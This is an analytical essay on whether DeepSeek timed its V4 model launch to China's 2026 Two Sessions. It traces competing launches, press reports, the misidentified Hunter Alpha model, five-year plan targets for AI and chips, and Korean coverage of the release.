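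Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong in January, and a regulatory filing on 13 February showed that it was planning a second listing in Shanghai. This gave it a further reason to release a strong model that week. Zhipu also raised the price of its coding subscription by 30 per cent that week, according to TrendForce.

DeepSeek's rivals thus acted on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. They risked little by launching early, but could have lost a great deal by waiting if V4 had appeared. DeepSeek was under less pressure to meet the holiday if V4 wasn't ready. It had a chatbot but no shopping business to promote, and its hedge-fund owner allowed it to put research ahead of sales, as The Express Tribune pointed out.

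### No evidence of coordination

The accounts of these launches contain no evidence that the companies coordinated their dates or that officials requested them. The companies mostly hindered each other. Tencent's messaging app, WeChat, blocked links that Qwen users tried to share for the free-order offer, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages*. WeChat had also blocked similar links from Baidu and from Tencent's own Yuanbao, so this was partly a general rule about spam, but companies following a common plan would have had little need to enforce it against each other.

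The clearest official intervention was an attempt to restrain the rush. On Friday 13 February, China's market regulator called in seven platforms, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance's Douyin, and told them to curb aggressive promotions and avoid cutthroat competition (Cheng (2026), in *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition*). The law firm CMS thought that the meeting "may have been related" to the AI giveaways, but it may equally have concerned food delivery, in which three of the seven platforms compete. Alibaba began a second wave of free orders the day after the meeting. Because the regulator's complaint was about prices and subsidies, another part of the government could still have welcomed the new models, but the complaint is hard to reconcile with a campaign directed by the government.

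The state broadcaster CCTV made ByteDance's cloud unit the exclusive AI cloud partner of its gala. This gave ByteDance a fixed date set by a state body, but the company also had strong commercial reasons to want the slot.

Global Times also praised Seedance 2.0 in an editorial on 11 February, a day before the official launch. The limited test had begun days earlier and videos from it were already public, so the editorial's timing isn't evidence of state direction.

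The choice of products supports the same conclusion. iFlytek had trained Spark X2 on Chinese chips alone, and Zhipu had adapted GLM-5 to run on several makes of Chinese chip, including Huawei's Ascend. Both would have suited a government that wanted to demonstrate technological self-reliance at the Two Sessions, but their developers released them three weeks before the meetings opened.

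## The report of a launch in early March

DeepSeek had not released V4 by the Lunar New Year, and six days later the press reported a new launch date. Between 23 and 27 February, Reuters and the Financial Times published three stories about the model, all based on unnamed sources. Only the last connected the launch with the Two Sessions.

### The Blackwell accusation

On Monday 23 February, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced. US export controls bar Blackwell shipments to China, so this could have violated them. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported the official's claim in a sentence that also described the model as "set to be released as soon as next week", meaning the week of 2 March. The wording doesn't make clear whether Reuters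 got that date from the official or someone else.

The official thought the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, but would not explain how DeepSeek had obtained them or how the US government knew. The official also said DeepSeek had probably relied on distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's output, using models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia declined to comment, and the Chinese embassy in Washington objected in general terms to the "expansive use of export controls".

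This accusation is hard to test, because the official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of the American chips and publicly claim to have trained the model on Huawei chips. Anyone who believed the prediction would treat a denial as further proof. The Information had earlier reported that DeepSeek was training its next model on smuggled chips, which gives the accusation some support, though both outlets may have relied on people in the US government.

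Readers could be as suspicious of the official's timing as of DeepSeek's. In December, Trump had decided to let Chinese companies buy the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced chip, but shipments were stalled over the conditions attached. Two former White House officials immediately linked the accusation to the sales. Chris McGuire told Reuters that it showed the danger of exporting any AI chips to China, and Saif Khan called H200 approvals a potential "lifeline" for Chinese AI companies. The week before an expected DeepSeek launch would have been a good time for an opponent of the sales to speak. But the official declined to discuss what the news meant for the H200, and the story doesn't explain why the conversation took place that Monday.

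### Early access for Huawei

Two days later, Reuters reported that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese suppliers early access to V4. Two people familiar with the matter said that the Chinese chipmakers had a head start of several weeks and that Nvidia and AMD had not received access. Early access lets a chipmaker's engineers adapt their software so that a new model runs efficiently from the first day. Developers usually offer it to Nvidia and AMD, whose chips are the most widely used, and DeepSeek had previously worked closely with Nvidia's technical staff.

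The two Reuters stories are compatible. The American official was talking about training, and early access mainly concerns inference, which means running a finished model. DeepSeek could have trained V4 on Nvidia chips and then prepared it to run on Huawei's.

If Huawei's engineers had been working on V4 for several weeks by 25 February, DeepSeek had probably settled the design by early that month, which fits the earlier forecast of a New Year launch. DeepSeek may not have finished training the model by then, since engineers can tune their software on an incomplete version. Reuters was vague about the release date, listing DeepSeek among the Chinese companies expected to unveil models "this month" when only three days of February remained.

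Reuters could not determine why DeepSeek had left out the American companies. Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, thought the decision was probably part of a Chinese government strategy to put US hardware and models at a disadvantage in China. He also expected little effect on Nvidia and AMD, because most businesses don't run DeepSeek's models. These were one analyst's opinions about chips, not about the launch date. About a week later, The Independent's *DeepSeek to release long-awaited AI model to challenge ChatGPT* (2026) stated that the move "is believed to be" part of a government strategy, without mentioning Bajarin.

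### What the Financial Times reported

The Financial Times story appeared on Friday 27 February and also relied on two unnamed people, whom Hwang, a reporter at DigitalToday, described as familiar with internal matters. They told the newspaper that DeepSeek was about to release V4 and that the model would generate pictures, video and text. They also said DeepSeek had worked with Huawei and Cambricon to optimize V4 for those companies' newest products.

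The political part of the story seems to have come from the Financial Times rather than its two sources. PYMNTS attributes the plan, the features and the chip work to the sources, but the connection with the Two Sessions only to "the report". It attributes to the newspaper itself the remark that the meetings could further establish DeepSeek as a national AI champion, meaning a company that the state and the public treat as the country's standard-bearer. That remark describes a possible consequence, and could be true even if nobody at DeepSeek had considered the political calendar. The meetings could also have raised DeepSeek's standing without a new model, as they had in 2025, when officials praised the company for R1.

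Most likely, the sources gave the date and the journalists noticed that the Two Sessions were the same week. Reuters had reported the same launch week four days earlier without mentioning the meetings, so the date was circulating before anyone attached a political meaning to it. The sources may still have mentioned the meetings, and the phrase "timed ahead of" may reflect that, but neither PYMNTS nor Digital Watch reports that they did.

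The date had better support than the motive. At least two people gave it, or three if the American official was the source of Reuters' "next week". Reuters' two sources on early access don't add to that number, because Reuters didn't attribute a launch date to them and they may have been the same people who spoke to the Financial Times. The sources were also fallible. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists no version of V4 that could even interpret images until August.

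### How the claim hardened

TechNode and The Independent both reported that the launch would happen "this week" without mentioning the Two Sessions. TechNode's four-sentence item, published on Monday 2 March, was credited to the Financial Times.

Other outlets repeated and strengthened the political connection. Digital Watch still placed the launch "ahead of" the meetings, but wrote that "analysts say the timing could reinforce" DeepSeek's position as a national champion. In PYMNTS's version, the remark came from the Financial Times and was about the meetings, so Digital Watch had changed both its source and its subject.

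Tech Jacks Solutions' *DeepSeek V4 Expected This Week as China's Flagship AI Model Returns* went further. It said V4 would arrive just before the meetings if the schedule held, and added "That timing isn't accidental" before turning to the model's features. The Financial Times report, as PYMNTS and Digital Watch relayed it, had offered no evidence that the timing was intentional.

By 3 March, the reported timing had also moved from before the meetings to during them. Skila AI's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) described the release as "timed to coincide with" the Two Sessions and dated the Financial Times report to 2 March, three days too late. The earlier version required a launch by the end of 3 March, but the new one allowed for a launch at any time until the legislature closed on 12 March.

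The chain's worst errors are in Editor J's *DeepSeek V4 Ready for Launch*, which names 4 March as the launch date. It says TechNode reported, citing DeepSeek insiders, that "a release this week is certain". TechNode reported only that DeepSeek "plans to" release the model, according to people familiar with the matter. Editor J also gives 4 March as the opening day of the National People's Congress. Only the advisory body opened that day. The Congress opened on Thursday 5 March, as Baptista and Chen of Reuters had written in their preview of the week.

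The launch date of 4 March probably came from careless copying. PYMNTS and Digital Watch both say the meetings begin on 4 March, the only exact date they give for that week. A writer who overlooked "ahead of" could easily have mistaken it for the launch date.

Editor J made a similar mistake about the chips, writing that DeepSeek "claims" to have trained V4 mainly on Huawei and Cambricon hardware. DeepSeek had made no public statement about V4's training. The American official who accused the company had only predicted that it would claim to have used Huawei chips.

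A later search for DeepSeek together with the Two Sessions would find pages that connect them but miss the coverage in TechNode and The Independent, which doesn't make that connection. This makes the political interpretation look more widely shared than it was.

### March without V4

DeepSeek did not release V4 on 2 or 3 March, or during the Two Sessions. Its change log lists no release that month, but it covers only the service for developers, so it doesn't rule out an unannounced change to the public chatbot like the one in February.

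People thought they had seen such a change on Monday 9 March, in the middle of the meetings. According to TechBriefly, a lighter model called "V4 Lite" appeared on DeepSeek's website that day. Gülen (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 and Tencent’s new Hunyuan model to launch in April*, wrote that it "briefly appeared" and took this as a sign that the V4 family was nearly complete. The most detailed description comes from a weak source, an AI forum user's post titled *DeepSeek V4 Status Report* (Evo, 2026). It cites Chinese technology media as reporting better coding performance and a knowledge cutoff (the date a model's training data ends) of May 2025.

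Longport had already reported the same cutoff for the February update, so the sighting is weaker evidence of a new model. Some users may have received or noticed that update late and given it a new name. DeepSeek never announced a model called V4 Lite, though "Lite" could have been a working name for V4-Flash.

Even if V4 Lite was an early version of V4, DeepSeek would have had to announce it to impress delegates or the foreign press during the Two Sessions. It appeared only as an unexplained label that a few users noticed on a website.

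### Hunter Alpha

On 11 March, two days after the supposed sighting, a free model named Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to dozens of AI models. The listing did not name the company behind it. Its profile listed 1 trillion parameters and a context window of up to 1 million tokens, which matched the specifications that had been circulating for V4. *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (Baptista, 2026) describes how developers tried to identify it.

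Reuters tested Hunter Alpha, and the chatbot gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date as for DeepSeek's own chatbot. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, called the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, "probably the strongest signal" of a link to DeepSeek. Dewhurst argued that a reasoning style is hard to disguise because it reflects how a developer trained the model. But Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, compared Hunter Alpha's token handling and signs of its architecture with DeepSeek's existing models and concluded that it was probably not V4.

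Ozkul was right. On Wednesday 18 March, Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, identified Hunter Alpha as an early test build of MiMo-V2-Pro, its model for running AI agents, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model team, had worked at DeepSeek and helped build R1, which may explain some of the resemblance in reasoning that Dewhurst noticed. Luo called the release a "quiet ambush", and RTHK used the word "ambush" in its headline, *Xiaomi admits being behind mystery AI model 'ambush'* (2026).

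The mistake was understandable because another Chinese company had recently tested a model anonymously. In February, a model called Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, and five days later Zhipu confirmed that it was part of its GLM-5 system. Such tests give a company a lot of data and opinions that its name hasn't influenced. Hunter Alpha's provider logged everything users typed and could use it to improve the model. By 15 March, the model had processed more than 160 billion tokens.

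But the evidence that the unidentified model was V4 had always been weak. Developers were comparing it with leaked specifications that DeepSeek had never confirmed, so a match could not establish what the model was. The shared cutoff date was also weak evidence, because Xiaomi's model turned out to have it too.

Hunter Alpha appeared during the Two Sessions, a day before the legislature closed. Neither Baptista nor The Standard linked its timing to the meetings, and the developers they quoted discussed only its technical features. If it had been V4, its release would have looked like the politically timed launch that the Financial Times report had led people to expect, though a week late.

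### The April date and DeepSeek's silence

By 16 March, the expected date had moved again. Whale Lab, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that V4 and a new Hunyuan model from Tencent would both come out in April. TechBriefly described this as an expectation, while Gülen wrote that the models "will launch" then and that the timeline "has shifted", as though DeepSeek had announced a postponement. Whale Lab was right about April. Its report also suggested that Hunter Alpha and a second anonymous model, Healer Alpha, could be early versions of V4, but it was wrong about at least Hunter Alpha.

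The April date also makes the Financial Times' sources look less well informed about how close the model was to release. Final testing can delay a launch that is a few days away by a week or two, but V4 slipped by more than seven weeks. Either DeepSeek ran into a serious problem at the last moment, or the sources thought the model was closer to completion than it was.

DeepSeek did not help anyone choose between the two. It did not respond when Reuters asked about the Blackwell accusation in February, about early access two days later, or about Hunter Alpha in March. It had never publicly given a launch date, so it had none to withdraw when the first week of March passed. After the accusation, it also had a reason to say nothing about V4, since any statement would have invited questions about the chips.

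DeepSeek's silence is slight evidence against the idea that it picked the week for publicity. If it wanted attention at the Two Sessions, it could have confirmed or hinted at the date once the Financial Times had published it. But Huawei drew a great deal of attention in 2023 by selling a phone without warning, and DeepSeek may have hoped for a similar surprise.

DeepSeek's next visible change came on 8 April, when it added a "quick mode" and an "expert mode" to its website. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek feature update sparks anticipation for V4 model* (2026) reported speculation that the expert mode was already running V4, and noted that a recent 12-hour outage had suggested the company was short of computing power. Two days later, an AFP story in TechCentral.ie's *Waiting for DeepSeek* (2026) still described V4 as "nowhere in sight".

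## What the Two Sessions of 2026 said about AI and chips

Officials said a lot about AI at the Two Sessions, even though V4 had not been released. On 5 March the legislature received three documents that cover it: the Government Work Report, the draft outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan and a report from the state planning commission. V4 would have illustrated several of their aims, such as open-source software and closer work between model developers and chipmakers.

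### Targets for AI, chips and computing power

The 15th Five-Year Plan is the first since large language models became popular and since the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, lists integrated circuits first among the technologies that need "decisive breakthroughs". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the government intends to use "extraordinary measures" to achieve them. The plan's chip projects include better advanced manufacturing, high-performance processors and high-density memory. Its AI projects include AI chips and the basic software for them, which developers need to switch easily from Nvidia.

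The plan also calls for joint work across "model–chip–cloud–application", so that companies building models, chips, cloud services and applications adapt their products to each other. DeepSeek was reportedly doing this already when it gave Huawei early access to V4.

In *Report on the Work of the Government* (2026), Premier Li Qiang promised new projects for "hyper-scale" computing clusters and joint planning of computing and electricity supply. The five-year plan commits only to feasibility studies for the clusters.

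The plan's AI Plus (AI+) program covers science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Examples range from forecasting wind and solar output to helping doctors in local clinics make diagnoses. Open-weight models suit the program because they make AI cheap to use in factories, logistics and robotics, as USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) argues. Li promised support for open-source AI communities, and the National Development and Reform Commission's *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026) claimed that China already led the world in open-source models.

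| Measure | Latest official figure | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in research and development spending | 9.1% in 2025 | More than 7% a year to 2030 |
| Core digital industries as a share of GDP | 10.5% in 2024 | 12.5% in 2030 |
| Size of the core AI industry | Over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 | None among the plan's main indicators |
| Users of large AI models | Over 600 million at the end of 2025 | None among the plan's main indicators |
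| Adoption of smart devices and AI agents | No figure in the plan's main indicators | Over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 |

The adoption targets come from AI Plus guidelines that the State Council issued in August 2025. The first two targets in the table are in the plan itself, which labels them "anticipatory", meaning the government expects to reach them but has not made them compulsory. The cut in carbon emissions is binding.

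None of the plan's 20 main indicators measures AI models or chips, so V4 would not have helped officials meet any of them directly. V4 could have encouraged adoption, but releasing it a few weeks earlier would have made little difference to a target for 2027.

### New wording since 2025

In the 2025 Work Report, Li promised to support the wide use of large models and the development of AI phones, robots and connected cars. The 2026 passage adds AI agents, large-scale commercial use and open-source communities. The 2026 report mentions large models only in its review of 2025, not among the tasks for 2026, so the emphasis moved further from building models towards using them.

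Officials interviewed by Huanqiu (2026), the Chinese-language site of Global Times, pointed out that the report also included measures to adapt employment policy to AI for the first time. They noted its use of a new term, "new infrastructure projects", for the computing clusters and their electricity supply. Guo Mingjun, who studies computing at a center under the planning commission, said that planning the two together would make computing greener and cheaper.

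The five-year plan also puts more emphasis on combining AI with other digital technologies than its predecessor did, according to CGTN (2026). Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted by MIT FutureTech, recalled that five years earlier Chinese science officials were still talking about catching up with the United States. Many researchers found the new plan more confident.

V4 would have particularly suited the new line on open-source communities, but Li could make that promise without the model because DeepSeek, Alibaba and others had already released many open-weight models.

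### Which companies officials named

None of the three documents names an AI company in its passages on AI and technology. Li named specific achievements from 2025, including the Tianwen-2 space probe and the aircraft carrier Fujian, and the plan names the C919 airliner, but these are all state projects. Li referred to private developers only collectively, in his line about Chinese models leading the open-source ecosystem. A model released in March 2026 would in any case have been too late for a review of 2025.

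Ministers and spokespeople could have mentioned V4 more easily, because they were taking questions that week. Lou Qinjian, the legislature's spokesman, held a press conference on 4 March, the day after the last possible date for a V4 release before the meetings. He said that innovation depended on "independently controllable" core technologies, according to CGTN (2026). The technology question reported in Xinhua's *China urges open, fair global sci-tech ecosystem while prioritizing self-reliance* (2026) was about humanoid robots. At the same event in 2025, Lou praised DeepSeek and credited its open-source approach with helping AI spread around the world, according to China Daily.

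Li Lecheng, the industry minister, spoke to reporters on 5 March. He said China had more than 6,200 AI companies, according to Caixin's *China Accelerates AI Push as Industry Surpasses 1.2 Trillion Yuan* (2026). His priorities for new products were brain-computer interfaces, autonomous vehicles and robots, as World Internet Conference (2026) reported. He also said that Chinese open-source models ranked first in the world by downloads, but he named no developer in the remarks reported in Xinhua's *China's AI ecosystem leads global adoption, powers innovation drive* (2026).

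Searches found no officials who named DeepSeek at the 2026 meetings. The searches did not include the name V4 or cover the remarks of the roughly 5,000 delegates and advisers, so someone may have mentioned the model or its absence in a group discussion.

Xinhua did name companies in its own article of 5 March, which listed DeepSeek's V3.2 among the most-used models on OpenRouter and mentioned ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's Qwen smart glasses. The article said that Chinese developers were competing to create a new "DeepSeek moment", but it did not mention V4, even though the press had been expecting the model that week. This is slight evidence that state media had not prepared for a launch, but editors could also have removed a reference to V4 once they knew it wasn't coming.

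DeepSeek came up in at least one interview tied to the meetings. Shen Jianguang, chief economist of the online retailer JD.com, cited it to Yang and Wang (2026) as an example of China's progress in AI, referring to the attention it had already received.

Economic Daily (2026) reported that Gao Wen, a computer scientist and member of the legislature, said everyone was afraid of missing out on "raising the lobster", the nickname for using a popular open-source AI agent. Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business and sits on the advisory body, wanted people to pay less attention to the race with the United States. In China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry* (2026), he argued that China could contribute more to the world through open source.

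A company could also get publicity from the meetings without launching anything. Zhou Yunjie, a legislator and chairman of the appliance maker Haier, told Xinhua that his company would invest at least 100 billion yuan over five years in basic technologies for AI products. If DeepSeek mainly wanted official attention, it could have announced V4's design or its work with Chinese chipmakers that week, even with the model unfinished.

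### How industrial policy reaches a private AI company

The state is a large customer, and the five-year plan promises more government purchases of technology developed in China. The plan also suggests that public bodies buy or lease computing power as a service. In February 2026, Zhang Yuzhuo, who heads the agency that oversees the largest state-owned companies, told them to become major providers of AI computing and to promote the use of AI, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026). A developer that wants these companies' business has good reason to make its models work on the chips in their data centers.

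The plan also promises to raise the tax deduction for research spending. Most Chinese companies can already deduct 200 yuan from their taxable profit for every 100 yuan they spend on research. Companies with official high-technology status pay profit tax at 15 per cent instead of the standard 25. Both benefits are worth most to profitable companies, and neither depends on when a company releases a product.

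In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some local governments in China were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. Those chips generally need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, and the discount offsets part of the extra cost. The same month, Reuters reported that officials had told data centers built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips. The rule matters to DeepSeek even if it owns none of those data centers, because its customers may want to run its models there.

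These measures affect what a developer builds and which chips it uses. Problems with those chips can delay a release, but a tax allowance or cheap electricity gives DeepSeek no reason to release a model on 3 March instead of 24 April.

Regulators have a more direct power. Under rules in force since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. The five-year plan calls for strengthening both registration and security assessments. A regulator could therefore delay a public service, or perhaps speed up its approval to meet a date officials preferred. However, faster approval would not have sped up V4's training or testing.

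### The failed attempt to train on Ascend

The best-documented case of officials influencing DeepSeek concerns its choice of chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that after R1 came out, the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, which the press called R2, on Ascend and had persistent technical problems. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

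Training is harder to run on a new chip than inference. Thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks, and one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up all the others. Inference can run on much smaller groups of chips, so a failure affects fewer of them.

One person told the newspaper that these problems were the main reason DeepSeek had not launched R2 in May as planned. No model of that name appeared in DeepSeek's release log. The account relies on unnamed sources, and "encouraged" could mean anything from a suggestion to something close to an order. But DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training, so the request was apparently not absolute.

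Officials also took an interest in DeepSeek's staff and finances. In March 2025 The Information reported that High-Flyer was holding some employees' passports and that local officials were screening potential investors. These reports make it plausible that officials could have asked for a launch date too, but none says they did.

The Ascend case is evidence that the state did not direct the timing of V4's release. If the report is right, officials pressed DeepSeek to make a change that delayed the model by months. Officials who cared most about the release date would have had reason to let DeepSeek use the hardware its engineers knew best. Other officials could still have wanted a March launch, since those who promote Chinese chips and those who organize publicity for the Two Sessions may not agree.

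### What a launch would have added

The Politburo, a body of senior Party leaders, discussed the draft five-year plan on 27 February, according to Wikipedia's *15th Five-Year Plan*. The plan was nearly settled by the time the Financial Times published its report on V4 that same day. A successful launch the following week might have encouraged a delegate to suggest stronger wording on open-source models, but the plan already supported them.

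V4 would mainly have given officials a new example. They could have presented it as an open-weight model, prepared with Huawei and Cambricon, that Chinese companies could use cheaply under AI Plus. Of the examples they already had, V3.2 dated from December, and Seedance 2.0 was not open-weight and was the subject of a dispute with Hollywood.

Citing V4 would also have been risky, because if Lou had praised it on 4 March as proof of independent technology, foreign reporters could have asked him on camera about the American accusation over Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Officials could avoid that question by praising Chinese open-source models in general, as Li Qiang and Li Lecheng did the next day.

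## How Korean and other press read the timing

The Korean outlets that wrote about V4 in early 2026 treated it mainly as a story about chips. Searches in Korean for V4 and the Two Sessions found no article that connected the two. But the searches returned very few Korean articles of any kind from February and March, so they could easily have missed one that did. The explicit political interpretations came from the Financial Times and from English-language sites that summarized it.

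### Seedance 2.0 and a second "DeepSeek shock"

Korean newspapers call the upheaval that R1 caused in January 2025 the "DeepSeek shock". On 19 February 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *The World Is Stunned by a 15-Second Chinese AI Video* reported forecasts of a second one. The article grouped ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, the Unitree robots that had performed martial arts at the state broadcaster's New Year gala, and DeepSeek's then-unreleased V4.

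Seedance got the most attention. The article described Ruairi Robinson's clip, in which Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise fight on a rooftop, and the American film industry's complaint. It also quoted the Chinese director Jia Zhangke, who planned to make a short film with the model and thought a film might soon need only a director.

The Asia Business Daily reported little about V4 itself. It said people expected the model to use Engram, a DeepSeek technique for reducing computing costs, and that a marked improvement in performance would affect the American-dominated market for AI processors. The article's theme was that China was catching up with the United States, and it drew its examples from the Lunar New Year. It did not mention the Two Sessions, which were two weeks away.

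### Korean reports of the March date

On 26 February, The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Keeps Latest AI Model "Undisclosed" to U.S. Chipmakers Like Nvidia* relayed the Reuters report on Huawei's early access. It credited the idea of a Chinese government strategy to the American analyst Ben Bajarin and added no Korean opinion. Bajarin also said that new AI coding tools had cut the time needed to make software run smoothly on a chip "from months to weeks". If so, Huawei could have been ready for a launch in early March after only a few weeks with the model.

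DigitalToday's item on the Financial Times report gave the launch window, the two unnamed sources and the work with Huawei and Cambricon. Hwang then added an unattributed interpretation that DeepSeek was trying to rely less on American chips and strengthen China's own chip industry. Hwang also wrote that the two Chinese chipmakers had helped "develop" V4, while PYMNTS and Digital Watch wrote that DeepSeek had worked with them to optimize it, which a chipmaker can help do without having helped create the model.

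Hwang left out the Two Sessions, although the Financial Times had mentioned them. The item is only a few sentences long, so the omission is little evidence of whether Hwang found the political timing convincing. Korean technology readers have more reason to care about chips than about DeepSeek's standing in Beijing.

The same site, DigitalToday, covered the Two Sessions about a week later in *China formalises 2030 semiconductor self-reliance strategy, Korean firms face benefits and threats*. The article mentions DeepSeek, but it describes the state helping AI companies rather than a company timing a launch to impress the state. It reported that China would invest more than 7 trillion yuan in power grids and AI computing in 2026, partly to support cheap, efficient models such as DeepSeek's. It does not mention that V4 had not appeared, which would have been natural to point out if its writer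 had thought of the model as the intended showpiece of the meetings.

### Korea's stake in Nvidia and memory chips

South Korea profits when Nvidia sells AI processors, because they often come with Korean memory. The Korean chipmaker SK hynix is a major supplier of high-bandwidth memory to Nvidia, according to The Korea Herald's *DeepSeek upends AI* (January 2025). This memory consists of stacked chips placed close to the processor so that it can read data quickly. AI models need a lot of it because the processor repeatedly fetches the model's parameters while producing an answer. If Chinese companies switch to Huawei's Ascend chips and China succeeds in making more of its own advanced memory, Korean suppliers could lose some sales.

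DigitalToday expected the effect on Korean companies to change over time. For now, China needs more advanced memory for the data centers it is quickly building, which helps Korean companies. Later, as Chinese chipmakers improve, they could take part of Korean companies' market in China. An unnamed industry official told the site that "China's speed is different from ours" and that Korean suppliers of chipmaking materials, parts and equipment had little time left to respond.

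Korea is also a large user of Nvidia's products. Its AI data centers run mostly on Nvidia processors, according to Financial News' *Jensen Huang's 'Worst-Case' Scenario Becomes Reality* (2026), published the day after V4's April preview. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said on a podcast that it would be a "very terrible outcome" if DeepSeek optimized its models for Huawei's chips. Financial News said Korean companies might have to adjust if the world stopped relying on one standard, and raised the question of whether Samsung Electronics and SK hynix would change their memory plans. But it reported the view that the effects on investment in data centers, software and electricity demand could stay limited for now.

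The first DeepSeek shock had increased Korean demand for Nvidia's chips. In February 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *Up to 5 Trillion Won Sought* reported growing support for a supplementary budget to buy processors. Ha Jungwoo, who led AI research at the internet company Naver, wanted the government to move faster than its plan for 30,000 processors by 2030. The newspaper put the price of an Nvidia H100 at roughly 50 million won, so that plan alone would cost about 1.5 trillion won. Ha also doubted that DeepSeek had developed its model as cheaply as people thought.

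Korean software companies have different interests from Korean chipmakers. They can build on DeepSeek's models, so a strong V4 would benefit them in some ways. *One Year After the DeepSeek Shock*, a reporter's column in The Asia Business Daily in January 2026, argued that Korean developers should worry less about originality and more about making good use of open-source models.

### Korean coverage after V4 came out

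Korean articles about the April preview relied heavily on foreign media, as the earlier ones had. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI 'V4'* drew on Bloomberg and emphasized DeepSeek's effort to reduce costs. Hwang, citing the Wall Street Journal, noted that DeepSeek had repeatedly put off major updates while Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance kept releasing theirs. This account presents the timing as a matter of competition, with rivals taking advantage of DeepSeek's delays, and does not connect it to the March meetings.

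Korea Economic Daily's *DeepSeek Cuts V4 API Input Prices to 1/40 of List* gave the Chinese state a larger role, attributing V4's low prices partly to government support, including electricity subsidies and High-Flyer's eligibility for tax breaks. It also cited Chinese chips and training on the output of American models.

The newspaper also wrote that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Chinese chips. Its evidence was a 26 April post in which Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, said that domestic computing power had supported V4. "Supported" could refer to running the model, not training it. Two days before the post, Baptista and Wang of Reuters had reported that DeepSeek had not disclosed which processors it used for training.

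The preview did not bring the second shock. According to Korea Economic Daily, critics found V4's performance disappointing, and it moved the markets much less than DeepSeek's earlier breakthrough. In May, Yoo's *DeepSeek V4 shock money pours into China AI beneficiaries* used "shock" to describe the money flowing into Chinese AI shares. Citing the South China Morning Post, Yoo named chip designers such as Cambricon and contract manufacturers such as SMIC as the likely winners. By July the worry had moved to Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 prompted the Financial News editorial *China's Rapid AI Advance Shows South Korea Cannot Rely on Semiconductors Alone* (2026).

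A day later, a reporter at the Korean financial news service Newspim, 배 (2026), in *[中 하드테크 IPO 빅뱅] ②AI 대표주자 '딥시크'. 제2 모멘텀 재현의 관건*, wrote that a new "DeepSeek moment" would depend above all on price, since V4 cost about a seventh as much as competing models. The article cited Chinese reports that the official version might come out that day or within days. Those reports were wrong by more than three weeks. The article did not suggest a political reason for the date.

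### DeepSeek as a national champion

The Financial Times suggested that the Two Sessions could strengthen DeepSeek's standing as a national champion, according to PYMNTS. Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu wrote the article, and its headline presented V4 as a new challenge to US rivals, according to a footnote in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026). The meetings were therefore probably not its main subject.

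The idea is reasonable, since Liang had met both Li Qiang and Xi Jinping in early 2025, and few other AI founders had received that much attention from the leadership. But by February 2026 state media were praising other Chinese AI companies too. Baptista reports in *ByteDance's AI Video Generator Creates Another DeepSeek Moment* that the state-owned newspaper Beijing Daily promoted the hashtag "from DeepSeek to Seedance, China's AI has succeeded". Devdiscourse's *ByteDance's new AI video model goes viral* reports that Global Times also compared Seedance 2.0 with R1 in an editorial.

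Digital Watch made the stronger claim that the timing of the launch could itself reinforce DeepSeek's position. If so, missing the week should have hurt the company. But a national AI fund bought a stake in it in June, so the missed date did no obvious harm to its standing with the state.

Tech Jacks Solutions, the consultancy that called the timing no accident, contrasted a Chinese lab launching a model for a political event with Anthropic and OpenAI fighting over access to the Pentagon. In the same article, it warned that all reporting on V4 was still "anticipatory" and that nobody could confirm the model's performance. It was not as careful about DeepSeek's motive, though it had even less evidence for that.

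The commission's bulletin of 2 April discussed V4 and the 15th Five-Year Plan one after the other but did not link the launch date with the meetings, even though the commission's staff look for connections between Chinese companies and state policy. They connected the two through hardware instead, citing reports that the authorities had pushed DeepSeek towards Chinese chips. A few days later, DIGITIMES Asia's *How DeepSeek V4 strengthens Huawei's role in China's AI stack*, from the Taiwanese trade press, wrote that V4 was "linking software, chips, and policy into a single system". The Standard carried an AFP story on the geopolitical meaning of DeepSeek's choice of chips. All three could discuss Chinese policy without relying on the March date, which had passed.

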